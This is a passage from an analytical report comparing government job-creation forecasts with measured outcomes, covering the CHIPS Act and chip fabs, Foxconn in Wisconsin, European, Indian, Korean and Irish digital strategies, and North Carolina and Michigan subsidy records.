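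The national economy had little room for extra jobs in 2021 and 2022. The labor market was the tightest in forty years, and the Federal Reserve soon began raising interest rates to cool it. Most people with the skills to work in a chip plant already had jobs.

### Arizona, where the building is furthest along

An average across 149 counties can hide what happens where most of the money goes. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a 2026 study by Wu and Liu for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, covers only Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion there through the 2030s. TSMC broke ground in April 2021, and its first new fab began large-volume production in late 2024. Intel's first new fab there did so a year later.

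For each of eleven industries, Wu and Liu chose 40 counties with a similar number of workers and weighted them so that their average matched Maricopa's trend before construction began. They excluded neighboring counties, which might have gained or lost workers because of the project, and counties with large chip investments. They estimated the project's effect as the difference between Maricopa and the weighted average after April 2021.

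The current version of *Where the CHIPS Fall* estimates an average gain of 11,500 to 16,400 jobs from then until the end of 2025. Construction accounts for the largest share and suppliers for most of the rest. Chip manufacturing, the industry the law was meant to expand, had no measurable net change in jobs.

TSMC did hire, and reported more than 3,000 workers at its Arizona site in early 2025. But Intel was cutting staff across the company at the same time, and the county's total shows only the net change. Whether TSMC's jobs count as additional depends on why Intel made its cuts. If Intel would have made them anyway, Maricopa would have had fewer chip workers without TSMC, and the estimate of zero is too low. If the new plants drew customers or subsidies away from Intel's older ones, they displaced some of the jobs Intel cut. Wu and Liu say their method can't distinguish between these two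 cases.

The number of factory jobs is small mainly because chipmaking uses a lot of machinery and few people. In 2022 the industry spent $100,000 per employee on buildings and equipment, compared with $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole. A forecaster who applied the ratio of jobs to investment for manufacturing as a whole would predict about six times too many jobs.

The supplier jobs also differed from those a multiplier of six might suggest. In an August 2026 draft, Wu and Liu found that more than 80% were in wholesale trade and technical services, such as selling and installing equipment. The firms that make the specialized chemicals and machines mostly stayed where they were, and Arizona's imports from Taiwan rose. Moving a chemical plant to Phoenix is profitable only once there are enough fabs to buy from it. An input-output model assumes that supplier jobs grow in fixed proportion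 to a fab's output, so it will overstate them in the early years, even if the suppliers eventually come.

The construction result is the strongest, but there is some doubt about it because Maricopa was already pulling ahead of similar counties in nonresidential building in 2017, before either project. Among the eight supplier industries, gains were statistically significant in four under one test but in only one under a stricter test. There were also signs of displacement. Consumer prices rose about five percentage points more than in the comparison areas, and employment in finance and professional services grew more slowly, although remote work may explain the slower job growth better than the chip plants do.

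The 11,500 to 16,400 jobs are not directly comparable with the 38,000 that CHIPS for America estimated for Arizona (a ratio of 0.30 to 0.43). The official estimate has no date or unit and covers the whole state, and the companies had spent less than a quarter of their $300 billion by the end of 2025. The Arizona Commerce Authority credits the industry with more than 25,000 new jobs since 2020. Since chip manufacturing in Maricopa added no jobs on net, that total probably includes many jobs in construction or at suppliers, or jobs that companies had announced but not yet filled.

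Wu and Liu's cost estimates depend heavily on the unit used. Their August draft put federal grants at about $550,000 per job, while the current version puts them at $136,000 to $190,000 per job-year. The draft divided $14.5 billion in grants by the 26,500 extra jobs it estimated for 2025, which treats each job as if it lasted only one year. The current version counts job-years since April 2021 and implies grants of only about $10.5 billion. The draft's $14.5 billion matches TSMC's award plus all of Intel's, although part of Intel's money was for Ohio and Oregon.

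Even the lower cost per job-year exceeds the White House's 2009 rule of $92,000 and the range of $22,000 to $125,000 that Wu and Liu take from studies of fiscal stimulus. Including the tax credits, which they estimated at $11.2 billion for the first fabs, would roughly double it. However, the calculation spreads the full grants over less than five years of work, so the cost per job-year will fall for as long as the plants keep running. The lower cost is close to Peterson's $185,000, but the similarity doesn't confirm it, because Hufbauer and Hogan estimated the cost of jobs in finished factories, while Wu and Liu's job-years are mostly in construction and at suppliers.

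### National employment and the 2030s

Erten and colleagues report that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly count of chip workers was about 185,000 in the two years before May 2021 and about 203,000 in the two years after Biden signed the law. That rise of 18,000 is close to their county-based estimate of 15,000 to 16,000. Employment then fell sharply from the middle of 2024, and the gain had nearly vanished by early 2025. The county-based estimate is an average over almost four years, so it includes the years of higher employment and only the first part of the decline.

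Employment has kept falling in a wider category that also includes circuit boards and other electronic components. AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), a staffing firm's compilation of official data, gives about 401,000 workers at the peak in early 2023 and 368,400 in March 2026. The drop of about 33,000 is larger than the total increase in chip employment after 2021, though some of the lost jobs were not in chipmaking.

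Neither series shows that the forecasts were wrong. A program can work even as the total falls, if the industry would have shrunk faster without it. More importantly, the companies expect to finish their funded projects between November 2024 and October 2033. By July 2025 they had reported completing 24 of 161 agreed milestones, according to AMTEC.

The early evidence could overstate or understate the lasting effect on jobs. Construction is near its peak at some sites, and those jobs will end when the building does. Most factory jobs have yet to start. Erten and colleagues also leave out new plants in counties that had no chip industry before, which makes their total too low. If Peterson's 43,000 permanent jobs appear and nothing else changes, American chipmakers will employ about 228,000 people in the mid-2030s, up from 185,000 before the bill, a forecast that can be checked.

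If semiconductor employment is high in 2033, it will be hard to tell why. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion in 2026, far more than the Commerce Department knew about when it published its forecast of 125,000 jobs. Demand for AI chips rose sharply after the CHIPS Act passed. President Trump has said that tariffs do more than grants to bring factories to America, so supporters of both policies will claim credit for any jobs that appear.

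Delays have pushed jobs into later years. Micron moved the opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to late 2030. Samsung postponed its plant in Taylor, Texas, while it waited for its grant. In 2023 TSMC delayed production at its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. TSMC proposed bringing workers from Taiwan, and local construction unions objected until the two sides reached a deal.

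### Ohio, Magdeburg and Wisconsin

National job forecasts add up the numbers for individual plants, and each plant's number depends on one company's plans. In January 2022 Intel promised to build two fabs near Columbus, Ohio, for $20 billion, creating 3,000 permanent jobs and 7,000 construction jobs. The investment came to almost $7 million per permanent job. Production was to begin in 2025. Construction started in the second half of 2022, and Intel raised its planned spending to $28 billion, but in February 2025 it postponed the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031.

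The jobs forecast for Ohio are therefore late, but the forecast has not been proved wrong. The government now has less power to hold Intel to it. In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged Intel's federal funding for a stake of about 10% in the company, and Intel said the deal released it from the project milestones in its original award. As a shareholder, the government can still press Intel to build, but if it wants its shares to rise, it may not want Intel to open a factory before the factory has customers.

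In March 2022, Intel made its other big promise of that period, another 3,000 permanent jobs at two fabs in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany. The budget later grew to €30 billion, of which the German government offered to pay almost €10 billion. Intel postponed the project in 2024 and dropped it in 2025, when it was losing money and cutting staff across the company. The realization ratio is therefore zero, although Germany did not have to pay the subsidy. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) cites this and Wolfspeed's cancellation of a smaller German plant as signs that subsidies alone are not enough.

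Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin was meant to make display panels instead of chips, but the deal was similar. In 2017 the company promised to invest $10 billion and employ 13,000 people in return for up to $2.85 billion in state tax credits, or about $219,000 per job. Foxconn then changed its mind several times about what to make there. At the end of 2019 the state counted 281 eligible workers, short of the 520 that Foxconn needed to claim its first credits. In 2021 Foxconn and the state signed a new contract for 1,454 jobs, $672 million of investment and up to $80 million in credits, or $55,000 per job.

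The revised promise was for 11% of the original number of jobs, and even that number may not be reached. Wisconsin protected most of its money by paying only for jobs that existed. Local governments had no such protection for the money they had spent on land and roads for a much larger factory.

These failures are famous and shouldn't be taken as typical. TSMC originally promised 1,600 jobs in Arizona and had nearly twice as many by early 2025, because the project had grown. Finding out how often companies keep their promises takes a larger sample of subsidy deals. The three failures do show that a company can change its plans for reasons that no multiplier includes, such as weak sales or a rival with better technology.

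### Supply security and the job numbers

Defenders of the CHIPS Act can reply that jobs were never its main purpose. By 2022 the United States had about 10% of the world's chipmaking capacity, down from 37% in 1990, and it depended on Taiwan for the most advanced chips. A war there could have stopped production of cars and weapons in America. Congress told the Commerce Department to prioritize projects that would close gaps in the supply chain and provide a secure supply. Wu and Liu attribute the high cost per job to these aims. Erten and colleagues add that nobody should have expected an enormous effect on employment, because chipmaking needs so little labor.

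The text of the law supports this reply, but the campaign for it emphasized jobs. Erten and colleagues call job creation "a main selling point" and arguably a key to getting the law through Congress. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* describes it as a central argument of the law's supporters. Goldberg agreed that such arguments may have been necessary to win votes from both parties. The Commerce Department also made employment part of the program by requiring applicants to pay prevailing wages and plan for training. Those seeking more than $150 million had to arrange access to childcare.

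Security is a good reason for the spending, but it does little to defend the forecast of 125,000 jobs. Officials chose to publish that figure, and they could have said instead that the plants would need few workers. If the fabs met the security goal with half the expected staff, chip buyers would benefit, but the forecast would still be twice the actual number of jobs.

The program has made some progress on security. TSMC's first Arizona fab is making more advanced chips than any earlier American plant. The Commerce Department expects the country's share of the most advanced processor chips to rise from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030, though Hufbauer and Hogan said only "maybe". They also complained that Congress never compared the subsidies with cheaper kinds of insurance, such as a government stockpile of chips.

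Erten and colleagues argue that the job estimates matter even to someone who cares only about security, because workers pay taxes and don't draw unemployment benefits, which lowers the net cost of a secure supply. That holds for workers who would otherwise have been unemployed, but there were few of them in 2021 and 2022, when the chip companies did most of their extra hiring.

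## National digital strategies

Job forecasts in national digital strategies are harder to check than Intel's promise for Ohio, where anyone can visit the site and count the workers. The strategies cover a whole economy and often name no particular project. Many of their job numbers also include everyone in an occupation, such as programming, whether or not the strategy had any connection to their jobs. Programmers work in banks, hospitals and ministries, and their numbers were growing before governments had digital strategies. A forecast can therefore come true even if the policy had no effect. The growth figures in national AI strategies have the same problem.

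### Europe's missing technology workers

The European Commission (2013) started a "Grand Coalition for Digital Jobs" to deal with the up to 900,000 vacancies it expected in information and communication technology (ICT) by 2015. Unlike a forecast of job creation, this forecast of unfilled jobs could prove too high because employers hired more people than expected.

The number had grown quickly. A year earlier, HRZone reported a Commission estimate, from the research firm IDC, of a shortage of up to 700,000 professionals by 2015. According to the *Launch of the Grand Coalition Conference report*, officials were still updating that estimate when the coalition started, and newer calculations gave roughly the same number, "possibly reaching up to 900,000". The headline figure was therefore the top of a range that was still being revised. The Irish government then dropped "up to" from the title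 of its announcement, MerrionStreet's *EU acts to fill 900,000 ICT vacancies predicted for 2015*.

IDC's figures show how the two kinds of forecast are related. It expected the number of ICT practitioners to rise from 4.7 million to 5.26 million in three years, with employers wanting up to 700,000 more. Total demand would then be 5.96 million. The table keeps demand at that level and changes only the number of workers available:

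| Workers available in 2015 | Employment growth | Unfilled jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5.26 million | 12% | 700,000 |
| 5.61 million | 19% | 350,000 |
| 5.96 million | 27% | 0 |

The faster employment grows, the more wrong the vacancy forecast becomes.

Employment did grow fast. According to IT Europa's *Number employed in IT jumps by a quarter*, which cites the EU's statistics office, the EU had 6.4 million ICT specialists in 2011 and about a quarter more in 2016. The increase was roughly 320,000 a year, compared with the Commission's "more than 100,000". As in Scotland, the official statistics and the forecast use different definitions, so only their growth rates are comparable. The official rate was about 4.6% a year, and IDC had forecast 3.8%.

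The Commission had worried that too few people were studying ICT. The number of ICT graduates in Europe fell from 127,000 in 2006 to 114,000 in 2010, according to MerrionStreet. But even if every graduate had taken an ICT job, 114,000 a year would account for only about a third of the later growth. The rest must have come from sources such as other degrees, other careers or other countries, or from statisticians reclassifying existing jobs. A forecaster who relied mainly on graduate numbers would have overestimated the shortage.

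It is much harder to find out how many jobs were vacant in 2015, because official vacancy counts often follow industries instead of occupations. The Dutch count, described in Statistics Netherlands' *Information and communication technology services*, covers telecommunications, programming and information-service companies, so it would include a vacancy for an accountant at a telecoms company but not one for a programmer at a bank. In 2016, 9% of EU businesses recruited or tried to recruit ICT specialists, and 41% of those, or about 4% of all businesses, had difficulty. These figures don't measure how many jobs stayed vacant.

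Later forecasts cast doubt on the 900,000 figure. In 2015 the research firm empirica expected 670,000 new ICT jobs by 2020 and thought the market "could absorb another 756,000" workers if they were available, according to *For Europe, a potential of more than 750,000 new ICT jobs* (2015). If 900,000 jobs had been empty in 2015 and the shortage was getting worse, the number for 2020 should have been higher than 900,000. Job Market Monitor's *Digital Skills In Europe* (2017) described the same 756,000 as "unfilled jobs", although they were jobs that employers might offer if there were more workers, not vacancies that anyone could count.

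The estimates did not converge as 2020 approached. In February 2019, Amsterdam Economic Board's *Continuously widening ICT skills gap acts as an opportunity* put the current shortage in six European countries at 477,000 and estimated that it could reach 1.26 million in 2020. That would have required the shortage to more than double in under two years, to a level two-thirds higher than empirica's figure for Europe as a whole.

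The Grand Coalition deserves little credit for the growth in employment, because ICT employment had already been growing by about 3% a year, even during the financial crisis. A smaller shortage than predicted doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. The Commission published its warning to persuade governments and companies to train more people, and if they did, the extra training would have reduced the shortage. To separate that effect from forecasting error, the Commission would have needed a second forecast that assumed the coalition was in place.

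### Digital India's 102 million jobs

India's cabinet approved the Digital India program in 2014. It was to cost about 1.13 trillion rupees, run until 2019 and connect 250,000 villages to broadband. According to *Cabinet approves Digital India programme aimed at creating a connected knowledge network*, the program was likely to create 17 million direct and 85 million indirect jobs.

The projected total of 102 million jobs looks questionable even without outcome data. India had a little under 500 million workers, so the new jobs would have made up more than a fifth of the workforce. The budget comes to about 11,000 rupees (roughly $180 at the time) per job, or about 66,000 rupees ($1,100) if only the direct jobs are counted. Private businesses that the program made possible would therefore have had to create most of the jobs, at five indirect jobs for each direct one.

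The figure of 17 million jobs may have started as a training target. The government also planned to train 17 million people for work in IT, telecoms and electronics, and someone may have counted each trainee as a job, though the match could be a coincidence. When a member of parliament asked how many people were likely to get work through Digital India in the next three years, the minister in charge, Ravi Shankar Prasad, began his answer with training plans, including IT courses for 10 million students. America's green-jobs grants showed that it is easier to train people than to get them into work.

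A realization ratio for Digital India would be hard to calculate even with perfect employment statistics. Surveys can count programmers, but they can't identify 85 million indirect workers scattered across shops, farms and transport companies. The program also had no clear starting point. Its official website, Digital India, describes it as "pulling together many existing schemes" under common branding, and the jobs those schemes would have created anyway are not additional. The website also says that many parts of the program are only process improvements that cost little.

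### South Korea's Digital New Deal

South Korea's forecast is easier to examine because it came with a budget for each project. In July 2020, *The Korean New Deal* (Government of the Republic of Korea, 2020) promised 1,901,000 jobs by 2025, including 903,000 from a "Digital New Deal" costing 58.2 trillion won (about $48 billion). Just weeks earlier, the government had planned only 330,000 digital jobs by 2022, for 13.4 trillion won (Ju, 2020, *The Two Pillars of the Korean New Deal Are 'Digital and Green'*).

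According to Jang's *No Sign of Global Leading Projects and Job Prospects Bleak*, officials estimated the jobs by multiplying the planned investment by an employment coefficient from the central bank. The coefficient, drawn from an input-output table, is the number of direct and indirect jobs per billion won of demand. Bang Ki-seon, a finance ministry official, called the result "a benchmarking figure rather than an exact job target".

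That method doesn't seem to explain the whole forecast. The coefficient for ICT services was 9.1, as Jang, in *Government Floods Public Jobs Despite Low Employment Effectiveness Compared to Budget*, reported, and at that rate 58.2 trillion won would support about 530,000 jobs. Most of the difference comes from two of the twelve digital projects:

| Project | Public money (trillion won) | Jobs forecast | Jobs per billion won |
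|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and using data | 6.4 | 295,000 | 46 |
| Moving very small businesses online | 1.0 | 120,000 | 120 |
| The other ten projects | 37.4 | 488,000 | 13 |

Private companies were to invest another 13.4 trillion won. If most of that went to the other ten projects, their rate would fall to about 10 jobs per billion won, close to the central bank's figures. But private money can't explain the rates for the first two. For data, the likely reason is that officials counted people doing short spells of simple work. A Korean broadcast, *Korean New Deal to create jobs through 'data labeling' for AI*, said that the wider data program would create some 390,000 jobs, three-quarters of them in labeling, such as drawing boxes around objects in photographs so that AI systems could learn to recognize them.

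From September to December 2020, the Digital New Deal's data projects and related work employed 38,882 people. Only 7,487 of them had direct jobs in areas such as development and design. The other 31,395 were crowd workers, who did small online tasks for an average of 41 hours a month. Three-quarters of the crowd workers earned less than 500,000 won (about $420) a month. These figures come from science ministry records that Kim Young-sik, an opposition lawmaker, released in 2021, as reported in Cha (2021), *62% of 'Digital New Deal' Workers Earn Less Than 500,000 Won Monthly*.

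Converting these workers to job-years makes the total much smaller. If a full-time month is about 174 hours, the crowd workers did the work of 7,400 full-time staff. Adding the direct employees, and assuming that they worked full time and that everyone worked all four months, gives

(7,400 + 7,487) × 4/12 ≈ 5,000 job-years.

The government spent 331.5 billion won on the work in 2020. It had planned for 46 jobs per billion won but had not specified how long a job would last. The work employed 117 people per billion won, more than twice the planned number, but provided only 15 job-years per billion, a third of the plan if each planned job is counted as one year.

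A separate emergency program had the same weakness. Officials first planned 104,000 public jobs in digital and remote work. According to Kim's *1 Trillion Won Spent on Hastily Created Non-Face-to-Face and Digital Jobs*, parliament then cut the budget by 8%, but the number of jobs rose to 115,000. The government managed this with low pay and short contracts. Many jobs lasted four months at most, and 2,300 people entering data about dams and tunnels had work for only two months.

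The government paid these workers directly, so it is easier to attribute the jobs to the program than it is in Europe or India. But not all of the jobs were additional. About 40% of the crowd workers in 2021 already had another job, so labeling gave them extra income but did not take them out of unemployment. The ministry had also run some of the projects since 2017 and only began classifying them as job programs in 2020.

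The strategy ended before 2025. In July 2021 President Moon Jae-in raised the target for the whole New Deal to 2.5 million jobs (Asia Economy, *Creation of 2.5 Million New Jobs by 2025*). By March 2022 the New Deal had disappeared from the budget guidelines (Kwon, *Stopping the 'Super Expansionary Fiscal Policy' Framework*), and that August the new government of Yoon Suk Yeol cut funding for some New Deal projects (Son, 2022, *'24 Trillion' Record-Breaking Expenditure Restructuring*). The OECD's *Korean New Deal* (2025) gives the New Deal's end year as 2022 and its status as "complete".

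Comparing actual jobs with the full forecast of 903,000 would therefore mix the forecasters' errors with the effects of a change of policy. The job-year figures for 2020 avoid that problem because Moon's government was still in office. They are a fair test of how much work the data projects provided for the money, at least in their first months, but they cover only a small part of the strategy.

Some of the data work continued after the strategy ended. State auditors found that the science ministry had spent more than 1.6 trillion won on 908 AI training datasets from 2017 to 2024, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). At the plan's rate of 46 jobs per billion won, that would pay for about 74,000 jobs, a quarter of the 295,000 forecast for data projects. The comparison is rough because the forecast also covered data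 projects other than these datasets. Some of the datasets duplicated others or could not be used for training, so any jobs the spending created did not always produce something useful.

In October 2022, when his party was in government, Kim told parliament that 80% of the workers had been short-term part-timers, according to *Digital New Deal Policy of Moon Administration* (Cha, 2022). Crowd workers made up a similar share in late 2020, but their share had fallen to about 65% in the first eight months of 2021.

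### Ireland and growth that was coming anyway

Ireland may have met its forecast. The Irish government's *Addressing Future Demand for High-Level ICT Skills* forecast 44,500 job openings in the period to 2018, including both new positions and replacements for people who retired or left. The *National Skills Bulletin* (2020) from SOLAS, the state training agency, shows ICT employment rose by 17,800 from 2014 to 2019, to 86,400.

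The forecast of 44,500 counts job openings, while the 17,800 figure is net growth, so their ratio of 0.4 isn't a valid measure of the forecast's accuracy. For the forecast to be right, about 26,700 openings would have had to come from people leaving, or roughly 7% of the workforce each year. That is plausible, but an employment count can't confirm it. The periods also don't match exactly, and SOLAS includes IT technicians, some of whom may not count as having "high-level" skills.

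Much of the growth would probably have happened without an ICT strategy. Employment in Ireland as a whole grew by 3.2% a year over the same period. At that rate, ICT would have gained

68,600 × (1.032⁵ − 1) ≈ 11,700 jobs,

or two-thirds of the actual increase. The other 6,100 jobs are an upper limit on the strategy's effect only if ICT would otherwise have grown no faster than the rest of the economy. In fact, it had been growing faster than other occupations in much of Europe. More than a third of Ireland's ICT workers were foreign nationals, about twice the national share, so employers had probably filled many of the jobs by recruiting abroad.

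### Making a forecast testable

Estonia's forecast is a better model. In 2021, OSKA, which forecasts the country's labor needs, predicted that the number of ICT specialists would grow by half by 2027. OSKA reviewed the forecast before the deadline in its *Information and Communication Technology monitoring* (2025) and still expects more than 40,000 specialists by 2027. It also found more software developers and project managers than expected, but fewer new system administrators, support staff and technicians. The total alone would have hidden these errors, which colleges can use to adjust their courses.

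OSKA forecast the labor market, not the effect of a policy. A government that wants credit for jobs also has to publish the employment it expects without the strategy. Suppose the official labor force survey counts 300,000 ICT specialists in 2025, and the government forecasts 360,000 in 2030 with the strategy and 345,000 without it. If the survey finds 350,000 in 2030, the ratio of actual to forecast employment is 0.97, and the ratio for growth is 0.83. But the strategy was supposed to add 15,000 jobs and seems to have added 5,000, so the ratio for its effect is 0.33.

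The government also has to name the occupations it is counting and keep the same definition until the forecast period ends. It should say whether it is counting people, full-time equivalents or job-years, and whether the figure refers to employment, openings or vacancies. It needs to state how much spending it assumes, so that readers don't mistake a later government's cuts for an error in the estimate of jobs per dollar. If a strategy combines older programs, the forecast should leave out the jobs they already support.

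The 345,000 figure is still a guess, and a government could set it low to make the strategy look good. An independent statistics office could produce it instead. Better still, the government could start the program in some randomly chosen regions a few years before others and compare how employment changes. This comparison might show the effects of training centers, grants and village broadband, but it would miss most of the effects of a national tax credit or a new law.

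## How large the errors are and where they arise

Most of the forecasts examined so far look too high, but only a few can be compared with outcomes well enough to calculate the error. The table lists the fairest comparisons first. It gives no ratio where the forecast and the outcome differ in units, definitions or periods, or where nobody measured the outcome.

| Program | Forecast | Outcome | Evidence | Ratio | Fair comparison? |
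|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Homes Grant, UK | 41,250 job-years | 5,600 job-years | Modeled from spending | 0.14 | Yes, though nobody counted workers |
| Green-jobs training, US | 81,254 people placed in jobs | 30,857 | Recipients' reports | 0.38 | Roughly; a quarter of the money was unspent |
| Offshore wind, Scotland | Up to 28,000 direct jobs | Under 6,735 in 2020 | Estimate that includes suppliers | Under 0.24 | Yes, as an upper limit |
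| Intel, Magdeburg | 3,000 permanent jobs | 0 | Canceled project | 0 | Yes |
| Data projects, South Korea | 46 jobs per billion won | 15 job-years per billion won | Ministry records | 0.33 | Only if each planned job meant a full year |
| Energy loan guarantees, US, without Ford | About 32,000 jobs | 3,545 permanent jobs | Energy Department count | 0.11 | Too early; half the money committed |
| Green Energy Act, Ontario | 50,000 jobs in three years | 13,000 after two | Government's own report | 0.26 | Too early |
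| CHIPS Act, industry forecast | 42,000 chip jobs | 15,000–16,000 | Comparison of counties | 0.37 | Too early |
| Foxconn, Wisconsin | 13,000 jobs | 281 in 2019 | State count | 0.02 | Too early, but the promise has since fallen to 1,454 |
| TSMC, Arizona | 1,600 jobs | Over 3,000 | Company report | 1.9 | No; the project is now far larger |
| Recovery Act clean energy, US | 720,000 job-years to 2012 | 900,000 to 2015 | Official estimate | None | No; different periods |
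| Recovery Act broadband, US | "Tens of thousands" | 9,000 direct jobs in mid-2012 | Recipients' reports | None | No; the forecast has no unit |
| Low-carbon strategy, Scotland | 130,000 jobs | 20,500 | Official survey | None | No; different definitions |
| CHIPS Act, official forecast | 125,000 jobs | No matching count | None | None | No; no date or duration |
| CHIPS Act in Arizona | 38,000 jobs | 11,500–16,400 in one county | Comparison of counties | None | No; different areas, no date |
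| Technology vacancies, EU | 900,000 unfilled jobs | No matching count | None | None | No |
| Digital India | 102 million jobs | No matching count | None | None | No |
| Technology skills, Ireland | 44,500 openings | 17,800 more workers | Official survey | None | No; openings against net growth |

The five fairest ratios range from 0 to 0.38. They are too few and too different to average, since one covers a single canceled factory and another covers a national training program. The table leaves out forecasts that are not yet due, such as those for the Inflation Reduction Act.

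### Four factors

A ratio gives the size of an error but not its cause. For that, it helps to split the ratio into four factors:

realization ratio = take-up × jobs per unit × additionality × duration

Each factor is the actual figure divided by the forecast figure. Take-up is how much of the planned activity happened, such as the number of homes insulated. Jobs per unit is the number of jobs for each home, trainee or factory. Additionality is the share of those jobs that exist only because of the program, and duration is how long they last.

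The Green Homes Grant is the easiest case to split. Officials expected to upgrade 600,000 homes and later expected 47,500, so take-up was 7.9%. Their forecast implied 0.138 jobs per home (82,500 ÷ 600,000), and their later estimate implied 0.118 (5,600 ÷ 47,500), or 86% as many. Multiplying the two gives

0.079 × 0.86 ≈ 0.068,

so the scheme supported 6.8% of the expected jobs, before any allowance for how long they lasted. Nearly all the error was take-up. If the scheme had reached every home but supported only 0.118 jobs at each, the total would have been about 70,700 jobs. With the original 0.138 jobs per home but only 47,500 homes, it would have been about 6,500.

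The later estimate covers twelve months instead of six, which doubles the ratio to 0.14. The choice of unit also affects the split. The National Audit Office reported expected spending of £256 million on vouchers, or about £5,400 per home, compared with £2,500 in the original budget. Measured in money, take-up was 17%, and each pound supported about 80% of the job-years forecast. Low take-up is the main problem on either measure, though both job figures are modeled.

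Other programs went wrong elsewhere:

| Program | Take-up | Jobs per unit | Duration | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Homes Grant | 0.079 | 0.86 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Green-jobs training | 0.90 | 0.42 | Left out | 0.38 |
| South Korean data projects | Left out | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The American training program fell short in job placement, not enrollment. South Korea's data projects hired more people than planned for the money, but the average job provided only about six or seven weeks of full-time work. Reporting only the number of people hired could have made the Korean projects look very successful.

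The table has no column for additionality because nobody measured it for these three programs. Additionality may be the most important factor in the chip program, because TSMC's hiring in Arizona coincided with job cuts at Intel. Duration also matters there, because the early gain in chip jobs that Erten and colleagues found did not last. Take-up has been less of a problem so far.

### Late jobs and missing jobs

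The take-up ratio also depends on when it is calculated. Today it would be the same for Intel's delayed plant in Ohio and its canceled one in Magdeburg, so it needs a note on what has been built and whether the money is still available.

Whether lateness counts as failure depends on the program's purpose. A chip plant that opens five years late can still employ people for decades, but a stimulus job that starts after the recovery has missed its purpose, even if it lasts.

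### Counting every deal

Auditors and reporters tend to investigate programs that are already in trouble, so the cases above may exaggerate how far forecasts usually miss. A better test would include every job promise, and some American states publish the records needed to do this for their subsidies to individual companies.

The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Economic Development Grant Report* (2024) covers all 426 awards since 2003 under the state's main program, the Job Development Investment Grant. Companies receive a share of the income tax withheld from their new workers' pay, and only if they hire. By mid-2024, 253 of the deals had ended:

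| How the deal ended | Deals | Jobs required | Jobs created | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 50 | 14,967 | 19,172 | 1.28 |
| Terminated after some payment | 96 | 31,422 | 17,907 | 0.57 |
| Terminated with no payment | 91 | 31,707 | 2,298 | 0.07 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 16 | 3,140 | None reported | 0 |
| Total | 253 | 81,236 | 39,377 | 0.48 |

Companies created about half the required jobs, which is better than any of the five fairest ratios among the earlier cases. As with the Green Homes Grant, much of the shortfall comes from activity that never got going. Deals withdrawn or terminated without payment account for more than three-quarters of the missing jobs. This is partly a result of the rules, under which a company that hires few people doesn't get paid.

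The ratio of 0.48 has errors in both directions. According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Job Development Investment Grant 2025 Annual Report*, officials often set the required minimum 10% below the company's target. If they had done so for every deal, companies would have created only about 44% of the jobs they projected. The ratio is also lowered by counting only ended deals, because a successful grant takes about a decade to complete and a failed one can end much sooner. A list of ended deals therefore includes too many failures, especially when a program is growing.

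The John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank that opposes these grants, overlooks that problem. Its *Job announcements aren't jobs* gives a failure rate of 81.6% among concluded deals, using the state's figures for the following year. It also counts every terminated deal as a complete failure, although many had created jobs. Its simpler figure is more reliable. Of all 449 deals, 222 had ended early, so the final share for that group must be at least 49%.

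The foundation also compares the 12,166 jobs announced per year in 2021–2025 with the 3,714 created per year in 2019–2023. Most of the announced jobs were not due yet, since companies usually have about four years to hire. Comparing the 3,714 with the 7,728 jobs announced per year in 2016–2020 gives 0.48 jobs created for each one announced, although the three-year lag between those periods is also approximate.

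Following all the deals from one period avoids the bias toward early failures. WRAL, a Raleigh broadcaster, did this for two North Carolina programs in *Under two governors, incentive programs miss the mark on hiring*. Companies had filled about 60% of the 42,500 jobs that Governor Perdue announced from 2009 to 2012. They had filled 44% of the jobs announced by her successor, Governor McCrory, but more of his deals still had time to run.

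The One North Carolina Fund, the second program in WRAL's count, usually pays its grants over three years, so successes don't take a decade to appear. According to the state's 2024 report, companies had created 32,862 of the 58,784 jobs required under the fund's 572 closed grants, a ratio of 0.56. The two programs overlap, so this evidence is not fully independent, but it also suggests that North Carolina gets roughly half the jobs companies promise.

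### Michigan's lower numbers

Michigan's record is much worse. From 1995 to 2011, the Michigan Economic Growth Authority (MEGA) gave companies tax credits for new jobs. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *MEGA Credited-Companies Created Only 18.9 Percent Of Projected Jobs Since 1995* reports that companies projected 186,923 jobs across 659 projects and created 35,369, or about 19%. Fewer than 4% of the projects created as many jobs as projected. The outlet belongs to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that campaigned against the credits, but the article came from a separate news service and used the state agency's data.

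The ratio was even lower for later deals, at 0.11, or 11%, for 434 credits approved from 2005 to 2011, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *MEGA Failure*. Those companies had less time to hire, and many had made their plans just before or during a deep recession. The state's Auditor General reported a higher figure, 28%, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Special Deals Yield Far Fewer Jobs Than Projected*, apparently because the auditor included credits for keeping existing jobs.

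An older Mackinac study helps to separate deals that never started from those that started but created fewer jobs than projected. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Déjà Vu All Over Again For Auditor General Report*, only 44% of Michigan's MEGA agreements went ahead, and only 18% of those were shown to have created the projected jobs on time.

The lowest ratio of reported to announced jobs, 9%, comes from a study that chose deals by their publicity. *Front Page Failures* (Hohman 2024), a Mackinac report, followed subsidy deals that made the front page of the Detroit Free Press from 2000 to 2020. The stories announced 123,060 jobs, and the state reported 10,889. Hohman counted zero jobs when a company stopped reporting to the state, even if it had hired people. Whirlpool had promised 400 jobs and last reported 552, but it counts as zero because it gave up its old credits for a new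 deal. Google and Toyota also count as zero, although they had reported 224 and 360 jobs.

Adding back those three companies' last reported jobs raises the total only to about 10%. The choice of headlines probably matters more. One story about federal grants for electric vehicles accounts for 40,000 of the promised jobs, nearly a third of the total, and covers some of the same battery plants as an earlier story on the list. Big announcements may also be less reliable than ordinary ones. *When do firms deliver on the jobs they promise* (Raghunandan, 2023) found that companies were less likely to meet the targets attached to a subsidy when they had issued a press release about it, probably because those subsidies were larger and had more ambitious targets. Subsidies with a government press release were more likely to succeed.

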